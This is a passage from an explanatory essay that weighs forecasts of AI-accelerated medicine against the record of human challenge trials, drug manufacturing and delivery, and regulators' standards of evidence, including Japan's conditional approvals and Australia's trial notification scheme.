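The trial also produced a surrogate marker for protection. Of the 62 vaccinated volunteers whose antibodies rose at least fourfold, 2 had moderate or severe cholera, compared with 4 of the 6 whose antibodies did not. The FDA agreed to accept this antibody response as evidence of protection when the company tested the vaccine in other groups of people. The marker would have been hard to establish in a field trial, because researchers would not have known which healthy participants had been exposed to the bacterium.

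However, Vaxchora's development as a whole was slow. Researchers in Maryland invented the vaccine in the 1980s. One manufacturer began seeking American approval but stopped production after changing owners, and another company took over in 2009. Approval for children came only in December 2020 (*Cholera Vaccine*, 2022).

The challenge result has since held up in one outbreak. Brault, Herry and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term effectiveness and impact of Vaxchora vaccine during the 2024 cholera outbreak*, estimate that Vaxchora was 87% effective in a village on the French island of Mayotte. The estimate comes from a model of the outbreak rather than a randomized trial, but it stayed between 75% and 91% under different assumptions.

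An older version of the vaccine protected American volunteers about as well as Vaxchora did. But in a four-year field trial of 67,508 people in Jakarta, Indonesia, where cholera was common, its efficacy was only 14%, which could have been chance. *Geographic disparities impacting oral vaccine performance* reports that 42% of people in Jakarta with high levels of cholera antibodies before vaccination responded to the vaccine, compared with 86% of those with low levels. Protection may also have faded over the four years. The results in American volunteers were therefore a good guide to protection in Mayotte, where few people had been exposed to cholera before, but not in Jakarta.

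### Typhoid

One challenge trial underestimated the efficacy of a typhoid vaccine. Jin, Gibani and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine*, tested a new type of typhoid vaccine in Oxford. Of the 103 volunteers who completed the trial, 24 of 31 in the control group developed typhoid infection, compared with 13 of 37 who had received the new vaccine. This gives an efficacy of 55%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 27% to 72%.

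The later field trial found a much higher efficacy, 79%. Shakya, Voysey and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine in Nepal*, followed 20,019 children for two years and recorded 13 cases in the vaccine group and 62 in the control group.

Part of the gap probably comes from what each trial counted as typhoid. The Oxford doctors tested volunteers' blood every day and treated anyone with typhoid bacteria in it, including people who felt well. In Nepal, such people would rarely have come to a clinic. When Jin and colleagues counted only volunteers who had a fever followed by bacteria in the blood, efficacy rose to 87%. They chose this definition after seeing the results, so the 87% figure is weaker evidence. The volunteers were probably also exposed to more bacteria than is usual in daily life, which may have overwhelmed some of the protection.

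The challenge trial was still useful because it came first. *Controlled human infectious models, a path forward in uncovering immunological correlates* credits it with providing key data for the World Health Organization (WHO), whose expert committee recommended this type of vaccine in October 2017, two years before the first results from Nepal. The committee also relied on antibody tests in children and an earlier field trial of a similar vaccine, but the challenge trial's efficacy figure of 55%, even if too low, was enough to help countries start planning.

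### Choosing malaria vaccines

Researchers have used challenge trials most often for malaria. *Reproducibility of malaria sporozoite challenge model in humans* found 70 such trials, with 2,329 volunteers, in papers published between 1990 and 2018. Most were meant to help choose which vaccines and drugs to test in large field trials.

RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine recommended by the WHO, was tested this way. *The Relationship between RTS,S Vaccine-Induced Antibodies, CD4+ T Cell Responses and Protection* describes a trial of two versions with different immune-boosting ingredients. The first fully protected 17 of 36 volunteers, and the second 14 of 44. A gap that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time, so the result suggested that the first version was better but didn't prove it. That version went on to Phase III, where it cut malaria in young children by about 36% over four years,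 according to *Recent Advances, Bottlenecks, and Future Directions in Plasmodium falciparum Vaccine Development*.

A later attempt to improve RTS,S was less successful. In an American challenge trial, delaying the third dose and making it smaller raised protection from about 63% to 87%. Researchers then compared smaller and full doses in children in Ghana and Kenya between 2017 and 2022. *Sustained efficacy of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine over 50 months of follow-up* reports that all the schedules gave substantial protection, but the smaller doses had no clear advantage. The challenge trial had instead tested adults who had never had malaria, soon after their last dose. Researchers can reduce such differences by running challenge trials where malaria is common, as Kapulu, Orenge and colleagues (2026) did in Kenya for *Malaria vaccine protection against intradermal or venous parasites*.

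*Malaria vaccine research and development*, an account of a WHO advisory committee's work, says that vaccines meant to stop the parasite before it reaches the blood should go to a field trial only after reaching a set level of efficacy in a challenge trial. That rule saves a lot of money, but it could also reject a vaccine that would have worked in African children, and without a field trial nobody would find out. The typhoid results show that such a mistake is possible.

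### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, supporters of challenge trials argued that deliberately infecting volunteers could speed up the first COVID-19 vaccines. The British government commissioned a group to prepare for such studies in early 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The first volunteers began only in March 2021, about three months after regulators authorised the first vaccines.

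The preparations included ethical review and a specialised hospital unit that could keep the virus from spreading. Even after these preparations, the first study tested only whether researchers could infect people safely and reliably, not whether a vaccine worked. Killingley and colleagues published the main results in 2022. Of 34 volunteers aged 18 to 30 who had no immunity, 18 became infected. None had a serious medical problem during the study.

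A COVID-19 challenge trial might not have saved much time even if everything had been ready. It would have needed about eight weeks, half as long as Moderna's Phase III trial took to produce its first result, but waiting for the safety data that the FDA required would have used up most of the time saved. Challenge trials save the most time when infections are rare or outbreaks are hard to predict, and COVID-19 was widespread in 2020.

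By the time the method was working, many people already had antibodies. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, tried to infect such people with the original virus but could not produce a lasting infection. This is a problem for vaccine trials, which need some of the control group to become infected. Researchers are still working on the method. In August 2026, MUSICC, an international project led by Imperial College London, was looking for volunteers for its second study. The project hopes to test vaccines that stop infection altogether.

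### Hepatitis C and influenza

Hepatitis C is a better candidate for challenge trials. There is no vaccine and no suitable laboratory animal, and the people most at risk, many of whom inject drugs, are hard to follow for years. The last field trial took six years and ended in 2018, according to the *Hepatitis C Open Letter* from 1Day Sooner, a charity that campaigns for challenge trials and represents volunteers. The charity expects a challenge trial to need no more than about 100 people per vaccine.

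The British programme is still at an early stage. Oxford BRC's *Funding announced for hepatitis C controlled human infection model trial* (2024) reported a grant of about £1.1 million in May 2024. An ethics committee approved the first study, a preparatory one that will infect nobody, in January 2026. According to its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Hepatitis C Inoculum Trial (HIT)* (2026), the planned start then slipped from March to June, and the study should finish at the end of 2027. *The HIT Study*, the team's own account, says that the next stage will infect about 20 volunteers and check that drugs can cure them. Vaccine trials can begin only after that.

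If the second stage takes about a year, the first vaccine result is unlikely before 2030, about six years after the grant. The last field trial took the same time. Later vaccines would benefit much more, since each could have a result in a year or two. More money and quicker approval might shorten the preparation, but infecting the second-stage volunteers, treating them and testing for a cure will still take time.

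Influenza is easier to study because the illness is short and researchers have infected volunteers with it since the 1930s. In September 2026, Canada began its first influenza challenge study in Montreal and Halifax (Chin, 2026, *A Canadian first*). This study is also meant to establish a method for testing later vaccines.

### The ethical argument

The main argument for challenge trials is that adults may accept a risk to help others. Living kidney donors do so, and roughly 1 in 10,000 dies from the operation. Delay also harms people. *Why 1Day Sooner needs EAs to sign up for hep C challenge*, a recruitment appeal to effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can), estimates that having the method for hepatitis C challenge trials ready one day sooner would save about 200 years of life. That figure depends on a vaccine working and on people at risk receiving it, neither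 of which is certain.

One objection to these trials is that doctors should not make healthy people ill. Defenders reply that Phase I trials already expose healthy people to drugs that may harm them and offer them no medical benefit. This is a good reply if the risks are similar. A 2023 review by Adams-Phipps and colleagues of 308 challenge studies, with about 15,000 participants, found no deaths. But most of those studies used infections that doctors understood well, so their safety record is weaker evidence about the risks of a new virus.

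*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that infected volunteers did slightly worse on tests of thinking than uninfected ones for up to a year, although none complained of lasting problems. The groups were small, so the difference may not be real. Still, nobody could have reliably estimated such long-term risks when the volunteers agreed to take part.

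The *Joint Statement on Hepatitis C Human Challenge Studies* (2023) says that drugs cure over 98% of people with hepatitis C who don't have advanced liver scarring, and that other drugs work for most of the rest. Volunteers would carry the virus for at most six months, whereas serious liver damage usually takes decades to develop. They could ask for treatment and leave the study at any time.

Critics also worry that payment will attract poor people to risks they would otherwise refuse. Paying less would not clearly be fairer, because volunteers would take the same risk for less money. Independent review of the risk, and care for anyone harmed, protect volunteers better than low pay does. In Kestelyn, *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics* (2026), medical and public health students in Vietnam cautiously supported challenge studies. They were more willing to take part if researchers guaranteed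 rescue treatment and long-term compensation for harm. They also worried about stigma and pressure from their families.

Past abuses give people reason to be suspicious of challenge trials. In the 1940s, American researchers in Guatemala deliberately exposed prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to sexually transmitted infections without their consent. Modern rules forbid this, but a serious injury in a challenge trial could still damage trust in vaccines in general.

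The ethical case also depends on how much the trial would achieve. It is strong for hepatitis C, which can be cured and is very difficult to study in field trials. It was weaker for COVID-19 in March 2021, when good vaccines already existed and the best reason for the study was that researchers might learn about later ones.

### What the method cannot speed up

Researchers cannot use this method for a disease such as Ebola, because the infection must be mild or curable. They also usually choose young, healthy volunteers, but many vaccines matter most for babies, pregnant women and old people. Antibody tests can extend the results to some other groups, as they did for Vaxchora in children aged 2 to 17, but the vaccine's American approval does not cover babies or people over 64.

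A challenge trial is also far too small to find rare harms. If none of Vaxchora's 95 vaccinated volunteers had a particular side effect, it could still affect about 1 person in 32, by the rule of three. The company therefore gave the vaccine to thousands more people in a separate trial. A challenge trial can't quickly show how long protection lasts, either. To find out whether a vaccine still works after five years, researchers have to wait five years before exposing the volunteers.

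Deliberate infection removes the wait for exposure, but the disease still takes its usual time to develop, which for cholera is a few days. A challenge trial with human papillomavirus might show within months that a vaccine prevents infection, but cervical cancer would take many years to appear, and no ethics committee would let researchers wait for it. For most cancers, Alzheimer's disease and ageing, researchers know of no single exposure that would bring on the condition within weeks, and they could not reliably reverse it afterwards. Challenge trials could therefore help with Amodei's forecast for infectious diseases, but they would barely help with those for cancer, Alzheimer's and lifespan.

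## Records of manufacturing and delivering new treatments

After a treatment passes its trials, companies must make enough of it and health systems must get it to patients. Amodei is confident about this stage because he thinks medicine has put its inventions to use unusually well, compared with technologies such as nuclear power. He is more cautious about the poorest countries, where he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could arrive within five to ten years.

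Recent treatments have spread at very different speeds. COVID-19 vaccines reached more than half of the world's population in a year, while drugs that cure hepatitis C have reached about a fifth of patients in ten years.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Most vaccination campaigns began in December 2020 or soon after. The figures in the table are approximate.

| End of | Total doses given worldwide | People with at least one dose, high-income countries | People with at least one dose, low-income countries |
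|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 0.6 billion | 15% | Almost none |
| June 2021 | 3.1 billion | 50% | 1% |
| September 2021 | 6.3 billion | 70% | 2% |
| December 2021 | 9.2 billion | 75% | 9% |
| December 2022 | 13 billion | 80% | 25% |

Advance payments from governments and the use of existing buildings helped companies move this fast. In September 2020 BioNTech agreed to buy a working biotechnology plant in Marburg, Germany, and take on its 300 trained staff. The plant began making vaccine in February 2021, and European regulators approved the plant in March, about six months after the deal.

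Some of the money spent on COVID-19 vaccines was wasted. The European Union had ordered up to 405 million doses of the German company CureVac's vaccine, which turned out to be only 48% effective. Haste also caused accidents. In early 2021 a factory in Baltimore contaminated the ingredients for up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and production there stopped for more than three months.

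For high-income countries, this record is about as favorable to Amodei's view as it could be. Low-income countries had to wait, partly for political reasons. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India stopped most exports in spring 2021 when its own cases surged. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. More factories would have eased the shortage, but governments would still have decided who got the first doses.

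### What sets the pace in a factory

How quickly a company can expand production depends on what it is making.

| Product | Main steps | Typical time for a batch | People a batch can treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | A series of chemical reactions, purification, pressing tablets | Weeks to months | About 30,000 (one tonne of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir) |
| Antibody | Growing cells in larger and larger tanks, collecting and purifying the antibody | About 2 months | About 2,700 for a year (the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab) |
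| Cell therapy | Collecting one patient's cells, changing their genes, growing and testing them | Weeks to months | 1 |

The antibody figure assumes a 15,000-litre tank that yields 50 kilograms, and a patient who needs about 18 grams a year. The cells need three or four weeks to multiply enough to fill the tank and about two more to produce the antibody. A company can run more tanks at the same time, but it can't make the cells grow or produce the antibody much faster.

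Injected drugs also need a sterile filling line. Before using a new line, staff usually run it three times with nutrient broth in place of the drug, keep the filled vials warm for 14 days and check whether anything has grown in them. A shorter wait might miss slow-growing microbes.

A new antibody plant typically takes four or five years. Construction takes two or three years, and the remaining time goes to testing the equipment, making several full-scale batches to show that the process is reliable, and passing inspection. Robots might build the plant much faster, but each test batch would still take about two months. If a company waited for approval before it started building, the plant could take up most of a five-year scenario. The company can avoid this delay by building during the trials, as vaccine makers did.

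### Obesity drugs

The FDA approved the obesity drug Wegovy (semaglutide) in June 2021. It is one of the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. Demand was very high and the American list price was more than $1,000 a month, so the manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, had a strong incentive to expand production. Yet the drug was in short supply in the United States from 2022 until February 2025.

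Filling the injection pens was one of the main bottlenecks. In December 2021 a contractor stopped filling them because of quality problems. Novo Nordisk later paid $11 billion for three existing filling plants. It also announced a new $4.1 billion plant in North Carolina in June 2024, which it planned to complete between 2027 and 2029.

The semaglutide pill that the FDA approved in December 2025 needs no injection pens. But the body absorbs so little of the drug from a pill that a week's pills contain about 70 times as much semaglutide as the weekly injection. The pill therefore moves much of the manufacturing burden from the lines that fill pens to the factories that make the active ingredient.

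Amodei could fairly count GLP-1 drugs as a success in rich countries. By November 2025, about one in eight American adults said they were taking one, according to a poll by the health research organisation KFF. But the WHO projected that fewer than 10% of the people worldwide who could benefit would have access by 2030.

### Treatments made one patient at a time

Tisagenlecleucel, the leukaemia treatment described earlier, is a CAR-T therapy. Doctors collect a patient's immune cells and send them to a factory, where staff add a gene that helps the cells recognise the cancer. The cells multiply for several days, pass safety tests and go back to the hospital. The process often takes three to five weeks, though some companies have cut it to about two.

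When a CAR-T therapy for the blood cancer myeloma reached the American market in 2021, there weren't enough manufacturing slots. Hospitals in one survey reported that patients typically waited six months for a slot, and that about a quarter of those on their lists died or entered a hospice before getting one.

A simple calculation shows why this kind of treatment is hard to expand. Suppose a plant has 50 clean rooms, each handling one patient's cells at a time. A batch takes 10 days, the plant runs 330 days a year and 5% of batches fail. The number of patients it can treat each year is

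50 × (330 ÷ 10) × 0.95 ≈ 1,570

About 20 million people worldwide develop cancer each year. The table shows how many plants it would take to treat all of them this way.

| Set-up | Patients per plant per year | Plants needed |
|---|---|---|
| One batch per room, 10 days | 1,570 | 12,800 |
| One batch per room, 5 days | 3,100 | 6,400 |
| 20 sealed machines per room, 10 days | 31,000 | 640 |
| 20 sealed machines per room, 5 days | 63,000 | 320 |

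Automation could therefore make a very large difference, mostly by fitting more batches into each room. It would be better still to change the immune cells inside the patient's body with an injection, because one product could then treat everyone and a plant could make it in bulk, like a vaccine. Researchers have begun small trials of this approach, and if AI helped it succeed, the calculation above would no longer matter.

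Manufacturing is only one of the limits on delivering Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease and the related blood disease beta thalassaemia. Doctors first collect the patient's blood stem cells, sometimes over several sessions. Editing and testing the cells can take up to six months. The patient then has chemotherapy, which clears out the old cells but can cause infertility, and spends about a month in hospital.

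The FDA first approved Casgevy in December 2023. BioSpace's *Vertex, CRISPR Set Lofty Goal for Casgevy Gene Therapy* reports that more than half a year later, no patient had received it. In 2025, about 300 people started the treatment process, and about 150 had their first cells collected. Wilder's *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that more than 750 people worldwide had started by autumn 2026.

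Far fewer patients have finished treatment. Wilder gives about 200 infusions for the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that figure is more likely to be the total since launch. The company receives revenue only when a patient gets the edited cells, and at the American list price of $2.2 million, the quarter's sales of $99 million would pay for about 45 infusions. Total sales since launch, about $344 million, would pay for roughly 160, or somewhat more if other countries pay less.

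On 1 July 2026 the FDA extended its approval of Casgevy to children aged two and over (FDA, 2026). The decision came 53 days after Vertex applied (Vertex, 2026), less than a third of the time it can take to prepare one patient's cells. Arranging payment has taken longer. Germany agreed to cover the treatment in May 2026, more than two years after the European Union approved it. Casgevy is now approved in 39 countries in North America, Europe and the Middle East, but in none in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with sickle cell disease live.

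Hospital capacity is another limit. Goodwin's *FDA Expands Indication for Vertex's CASGEVY to Children* (2026) reports more than 75 treatment centres. If 75 centres each treated two people a month, they would treat 1,800 a year. At that rate, they would need about 11 years to treat the roughly 20,000 Americans with severe sickle cell disease, even if they treated no one else. Vertex is developing a gentler alternative to the chemotherapy that prepares patients for treatment. It might persuade more patients to have the treatment and shorten their hospital stay, but it has not yet reached human trials.

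### Hepatitis C

Hepatitis C is a harder case for Amodei because the treatment is an ordinary course of pills. WHO's *Efforts to eliminate hepatitis delivers gains but more action needed* (2026) reports that a 12-week course cures about 95% of patients, but only 20% of people with the disease have been treated since 2015. In 2024, about 240,000 people died from it and 900,000 caught it. WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* (2026) reports that deaths have fallen by only 12% since 2015. Hepatitis C is not yet cured if "cured" means that most patients have received the treatment.

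Improving a drug helps little if few patients take it. If 20% of patients take a drug that cures 95% of those who take it, 19% of all patients are cured, and a perfect drug would raise that to only 20%.

Price was the first obstacle to treating hepatitis C with the new drugs. A course of sofosbuvir cost $84,000 in the United States when it arrived in 2013, but some countries now pay less than $100 for a course of generic drugs. Diagnosis remains difficult because the infection usually causes no symptoms for years, and many people were still undiagnosed in 2022. *The burden of chronic hepatitis B and C in 2022* estimates that 25.7 million people had been diagnosed by then and that about half as many, 12.5 million, had received the new drugs.

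People who inject drugs account for 44% of new infections, and many avoid clinics because they fear contempt or arrest. Treatment doesn't protect them from catching the virus again, so they also need clean needles.

A determined government can move much faster. Egypt, which Trefethen cited as a success, tested nearly 50 million people for hepatitis C in about seven months in 2018 and 2019 and offered free treatment to those infected. An AI could help other governments plan such a campaign, but only if they decided to run one.

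Vaccines can have the same problem. A vaccine against hepatitis B has existed since the 1980s and protects more than 95% of those who receive it. In the WHO's African region, only 17% of newborns get the dose they should have at birth.

### A faster rollout for HIV prevention

Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that is nearly 100% effective at preventing HIV infection, is spreading much faster. AVAC's *Now What with Injectable LEN for PrEP* reports that the trial results came in 2024 and that by the end of that year the drug's maker, Gilead, had licensed six companies to make cheap copies.

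The FDA approved lenacapavir for HIV prevention in June 2025. It was the first HIV prevention product to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year, according to The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026). By contrast, rich countries were using effective combinations of HIV drugs from 1996, but only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them at the end of 2003. Three decades after those combinations came into use, 32.1 million people worldwide receive HIV treatment, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026).

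By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir. In South Africa, 55,123 people had started on it by 7 September, after a June launch, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). This is good uptake for a new product, but about 1.3 million people worldwide acquired HIV in 2024, and nobody can predict exactly who will be infected next. Everyone who starts has to return every six months, so clinics will need more staff each year just to keep existing users protected.

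The first generic lenacapavir arrived in Zambia in November 2026, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). That was about two years after Gilead granted the licences, even though the generic makers already knew that the drug worked. UNAIDS expects generics to cost $40 per person per year in eligible countries from 2027, compared with an American list price of more than $28,000. Delivering the drug also requires money for nurses and HIV tests, and UNAIDS reports that international aid for HIV fell by 18% in 2025.

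### Limits that AI and robots could loosen

AI and robots could plausibly do a lot to ease physical shortages by designing and building factories faster, detecting failing batches early and running thousands of small cell-processing machines. AI could also help with diagnosis, for instance by searching medical records for people who probably have hepatitis C, and take over some of the work of scarce specialists.

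Amodei's best suggestion is to invent treatments that are easier to deliver. A single-dose malaria vaccine would spare health workers from treating each new infection. Genetic changes that spread through wild mosquitoes might protect whole regions without anyone visiting a clinic. But such projects need political consent. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso stopped a research project on genetically modified mosquitoes after a campaign against it.

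People in rich countries can lose trust in a treatment too. In 2013 Japan's government stopped recommending the HPV vaccine after reports of side effects that later studies did not confirm. The share of girls who received it fell from about 70% to less than 1%, and the government did not fully resume its recommendation until 2022. Amodei expects such opposition to fade because he thinks most people eventually adopt useful health technologies. He may be right, but the interruption in Japan lasted almost nine years, close to the ten years at the upper end of his forecast.

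People also stop taking drugs they once wanted. In a large American study published in 2025, about 65% of people without diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug stopped within a year, some because of its cost or side effects. Cheap pills for high blood pressure have existed for decades, yet just over one in five of the 1.4 billion adults with the condition have it under control. An AI coach that reminded and advised patients might improve adherence a good deal. Healthy people taking a pill against ageing would need such help even more, because they would have to take it for decades without feeling any different.

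### Smallpox

Amodei cites the eradication of smallpox as a reason for optimism about delivery. Edward Jenner tested the first smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, 181 years later. For most of that time, no international body was trying to eradicate the disease. The WHO adopted the goal in 1959 but gave it little money. In 1967, when smallpox still infected more than 10 million people a year, the WHO began a much stronger campaign that ended natural transmission in about ten years.

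The smallpox eradication campaign used a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that needed only about a quarter as much vaccine per person. Health workers also learned to search for cases and vaccinate the people around them, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating everyone. AI might well produce improvements like these, but the campaign also depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and on thousands of workers whom villagers were willing to let in.

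Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. Its rash was obvious, it had no animal host, and one vaccination protected people for years. Polio is harder because most infected people have no symptoms. Wild polio was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, 70 years after the first vaccine. Cancer and ageing could not be eradicated in this way. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox once it was gone, but health systems would have to deliver a cure for cancer to new patients every year.

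## Decisions about how much evidence to require

Before a health system can deliver a treatment, a regulator has to accept the evidence for it. The regulator can err by approving a useless or harmful drug (a **type I error**) or by rejecting or delaying a good one (a **type II error**). For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard of proof keeps more bad drugs off the market, but more patients die because a good drug was rejected or delayed.

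The public is more likely to notice the harm from approving a bad drug than the harm from delaying a good one. According to *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the American free-market think tank FEE, journalists can find and name the victims of a bad drug, but people who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". If so, the FDA has a reason to be too cautious.

### A calculation for each disease

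Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate how cautious the agency should be. They looked for the standard of proof that would do patients the least harm overall, using five estimates:

- **Harm from a useless drug:** 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 means no loss of health and 1 means death. This comes from American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment.
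- **Harm from missing a good drug:** the severity of the disease on the same scale, based on deaths and disability under existing treatments.
- **Number of patients:** everyone in the United States with the disease.
- **Cost of delay:** for each extra person per group in the trial, 0.004% of the total harm of rejecting a good drug.
- **Chance that the drug works:** 50% before the trial begins. Statisticians call this starting estimate the **prior**.

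Trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. This is half of the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The other half is the chance that such a drug will look harmful. The calculation gives very different figures for different diseases.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
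| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The final version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), estimates the optimal threshold at 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual standard is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lenient for milder ones.

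The basic argument is hard to fault, since a person dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a drug that turns out not to work, but the exact figures deserve less trust. Prostate cancer gets a low severity because the calculation averages over millions of men, most of whom are not dying of it, so the resulting standard would be strict even for a drug meant for men who are. The calculation also bases the harm from delay only on the number of participants, leaving out the length of follow-up, which a looser standard would not shorten.

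### When a drug will probably work

If AI makes drugs more likely to work, the prior rises and the best standard of proof becomes looser. For a trial with *n* people per group, a drug should pass if it beats the placebo by at least this many standard errors (a measure of how far luck alone typically moves the result):

z = θ/2 − (1/θ) × ln[p × c₂ ÷ ((1 − p) × c₁)]

Here *p* is the prior, *c₁* is the harm from a useless drug, and *c₂* is the severity of the disease. θ is the average result a working drug would produce, in standard errors. The usual standard is a *z* of 1.96.

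For the Alzheimer's trial in the table, θ is 3.8, *c₁* is 0.07 and *c₂* is 0.18. If the trial size stays the same, the prior changes the standard as follows.

| Chance the drug works, before the trial | Required result (z) | Chance of approving a useless drug | Share of approved drugs that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.23 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.65 | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 14% | 1.6% |

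When drugs entering trials have a 90% chance of working, the regulator can accept much weaker results and still have a smaller share of useless drugs among those it approves, because few useless drugs enter the trials.

With a prior that high, on the same figures, it is better to approve the drug without a trial. Immediate approval carries a 10% chance of doing 0.07 of harm to each patient, or 0.007 on average. A trial with 1,845 people per group would delay a drug that probably works, for an average loss of about 0.012 per patient. No smaller trial does better. Immediate approval is the better choice whenever the prior is above about 84%.

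A small change in the prior can greatly change the best threshold. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the prior from 50% to 60% for pancreatic cancer moves the best threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%. The threshold would rise only to about 33% if the trial's size stayed the same, but the calculation also shrinks the trial to about 690 people per group. A trial with a threshold above 50% barely tests the drug, because the drug would be approved even if the treated patients did very slightly worse than the control group.

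Current practice mostly ignores prior information about a drug. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, reviews methods for setting the two error rates together and notes that a regulator who insists on a fixed type I error rate has to discard all such information. The FDA has begun to relax this practice. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's January draft guidance allows some designs that depart from the usual error rate, if the company and the FDA agree beforehand.

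### The missing track record

The main objection to using a high prior for AI-designed drugs is that nobody knows what it should be. A model's confidence in its own designs is not enough, since developers also expect their drugs to work and about nine in ten fail. No AI-discovered drug has FDA approval yet. Eighteen would have to succeed in Phase III, with no failures, before anyone could be 95% sure that the true success rate was above 84%. Even if the trials ran in parallel, they would take almost four years at the current median length. A good record in psoriasis would also be weak evidence that AI-designed drugs would work for Alzheimer's disease.

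Overestimating the share of treatments that work leads to underestimating how many positive results are false. *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) gives the example of trials with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If only one in ten of the treatments works, 36% of the positive results are false.

Looser rules could also lower the prior probability that a tested drug works, by changing which drugs companies choose to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) compares the cost of a trial, C, with the profit from approval, R. If the chance of approving a useless drug exceeds C/R, companies can make money on average by testing drugs they know to be useless, and nearly all approvals could be false. The paper recommends a threshold of about C/(4R). If a trial costs $100 million and approval brings in $1 billion,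 the recommended threshold is 2.5%, the usual figure. A threshold of 27.9% would be well above C/R, which is 10% in this example, so testing useless drugs would be profitable on average. Cheaper trials would increase this incentive, so if AI halved the cost of a trial without changing the profit, the threshold should also be halved.

This argument assumes that companies care only about money and that nobody else screens the drugs. But it still makes Montazerhodjat and Lo's highest thresholds look unsafe as a general rule. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA could estimate the prior itself, because it sees confidential data from the whole industry. To do that for AI-designed drugs, the agency could ask companies to file a forecast before each trial, then compare the forecasts with the results.

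### Japan's conditional approvals

Japan has tested a looser standard for regenerative medicine, which includes cell and gene therapies. Since November 2014, its government has been able to approve such a product for up to seven years if the product appears safe and is likely to work. The company sells it while collecting the remaining evidence, and the public insurance system pays most of the bill.

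HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells for severe heart failure, received conditional approval in 2015 after a seven-patient trial with no control group. In 2024 government advisers concluded that the follow-up data did not show fewer heart-related deaths among treated patients than among similar untreated patients, and the product left the market. Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked leg arteries, received conditional approval in 2019. Its maker withdrew the application for full approval in 2024, after a later study did not reproduce the earlier results.

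These cases can be read as a success because Japan eventually removed products that had not been shown to work. Patients got treatment sooner, but the evidence came no faster. Japan took about nine years to reach a verdict on HeartSheet, longer than a typical drug spends in human trials. The follow-up compared patients who had received the product with others who had not, instead of assigning them at random, so even a favourable result would have been open to doubt.

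### Right to try

The United States has gone further for some patients. Under the federal Right to Try Act of 2018, people with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial don't need the FDA's permission to take a drug that has passed Phase I. Companies don't have to supply the drug, and the FDA's yearly summaries list only a few drugs provided this way.

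The right-to-try law lets patients seek unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission, but the FDA already allowed about 99% of such requests under an older programme called expanded access, often within days. Companies are more likely than the FDA to refuse, because they have little of the drug to spare or fear that very sick patients will make it look dangerous. Right to try also produces little evidence about the drugs, since nobody compares the patients with a control group and the law limits how the FDA can use their results.

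Montana has extended the idea to people who are not dying, with a 2025 law that lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have passed only Phase I trials. Longevity campaigners welcomed the law. But Phase I trials give almost no information about harm from years of use, which is what healthy people taking an anti-ageing drug would most need to know.

### Australia's notification scheme

Australia's reform changed how research starts and kept the standard for selling a drug. For most early trials, a company needs approval from an ethics committee, which also reviews the science, and then only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports that Australian trials can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol. Teslo wants a similar scheme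 in America and estimates, from informal interviews with industry leaders, that the Australian system is about twice as fast as the American one.

A regulator's permission does not guarantee that a trial is safe. British officials had authorised the 2006 trial of TGN1412, and French officials had authorised a 2016 trial in Rennes in which one volunteer died. However, these disasters can't show how many others the regulators prevented. Australia's scheme is popular partly for its speed, but companies also go there for tax refunds, which can cover more than 40% of a small company's research spending.

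A faster start would matter most if AI developers have to learn from one round of early trials after another, as Teslo expects. If they need five rounds and wait six months less to start each one, they save two and a half years.

### American reforms in 2025 and 2026

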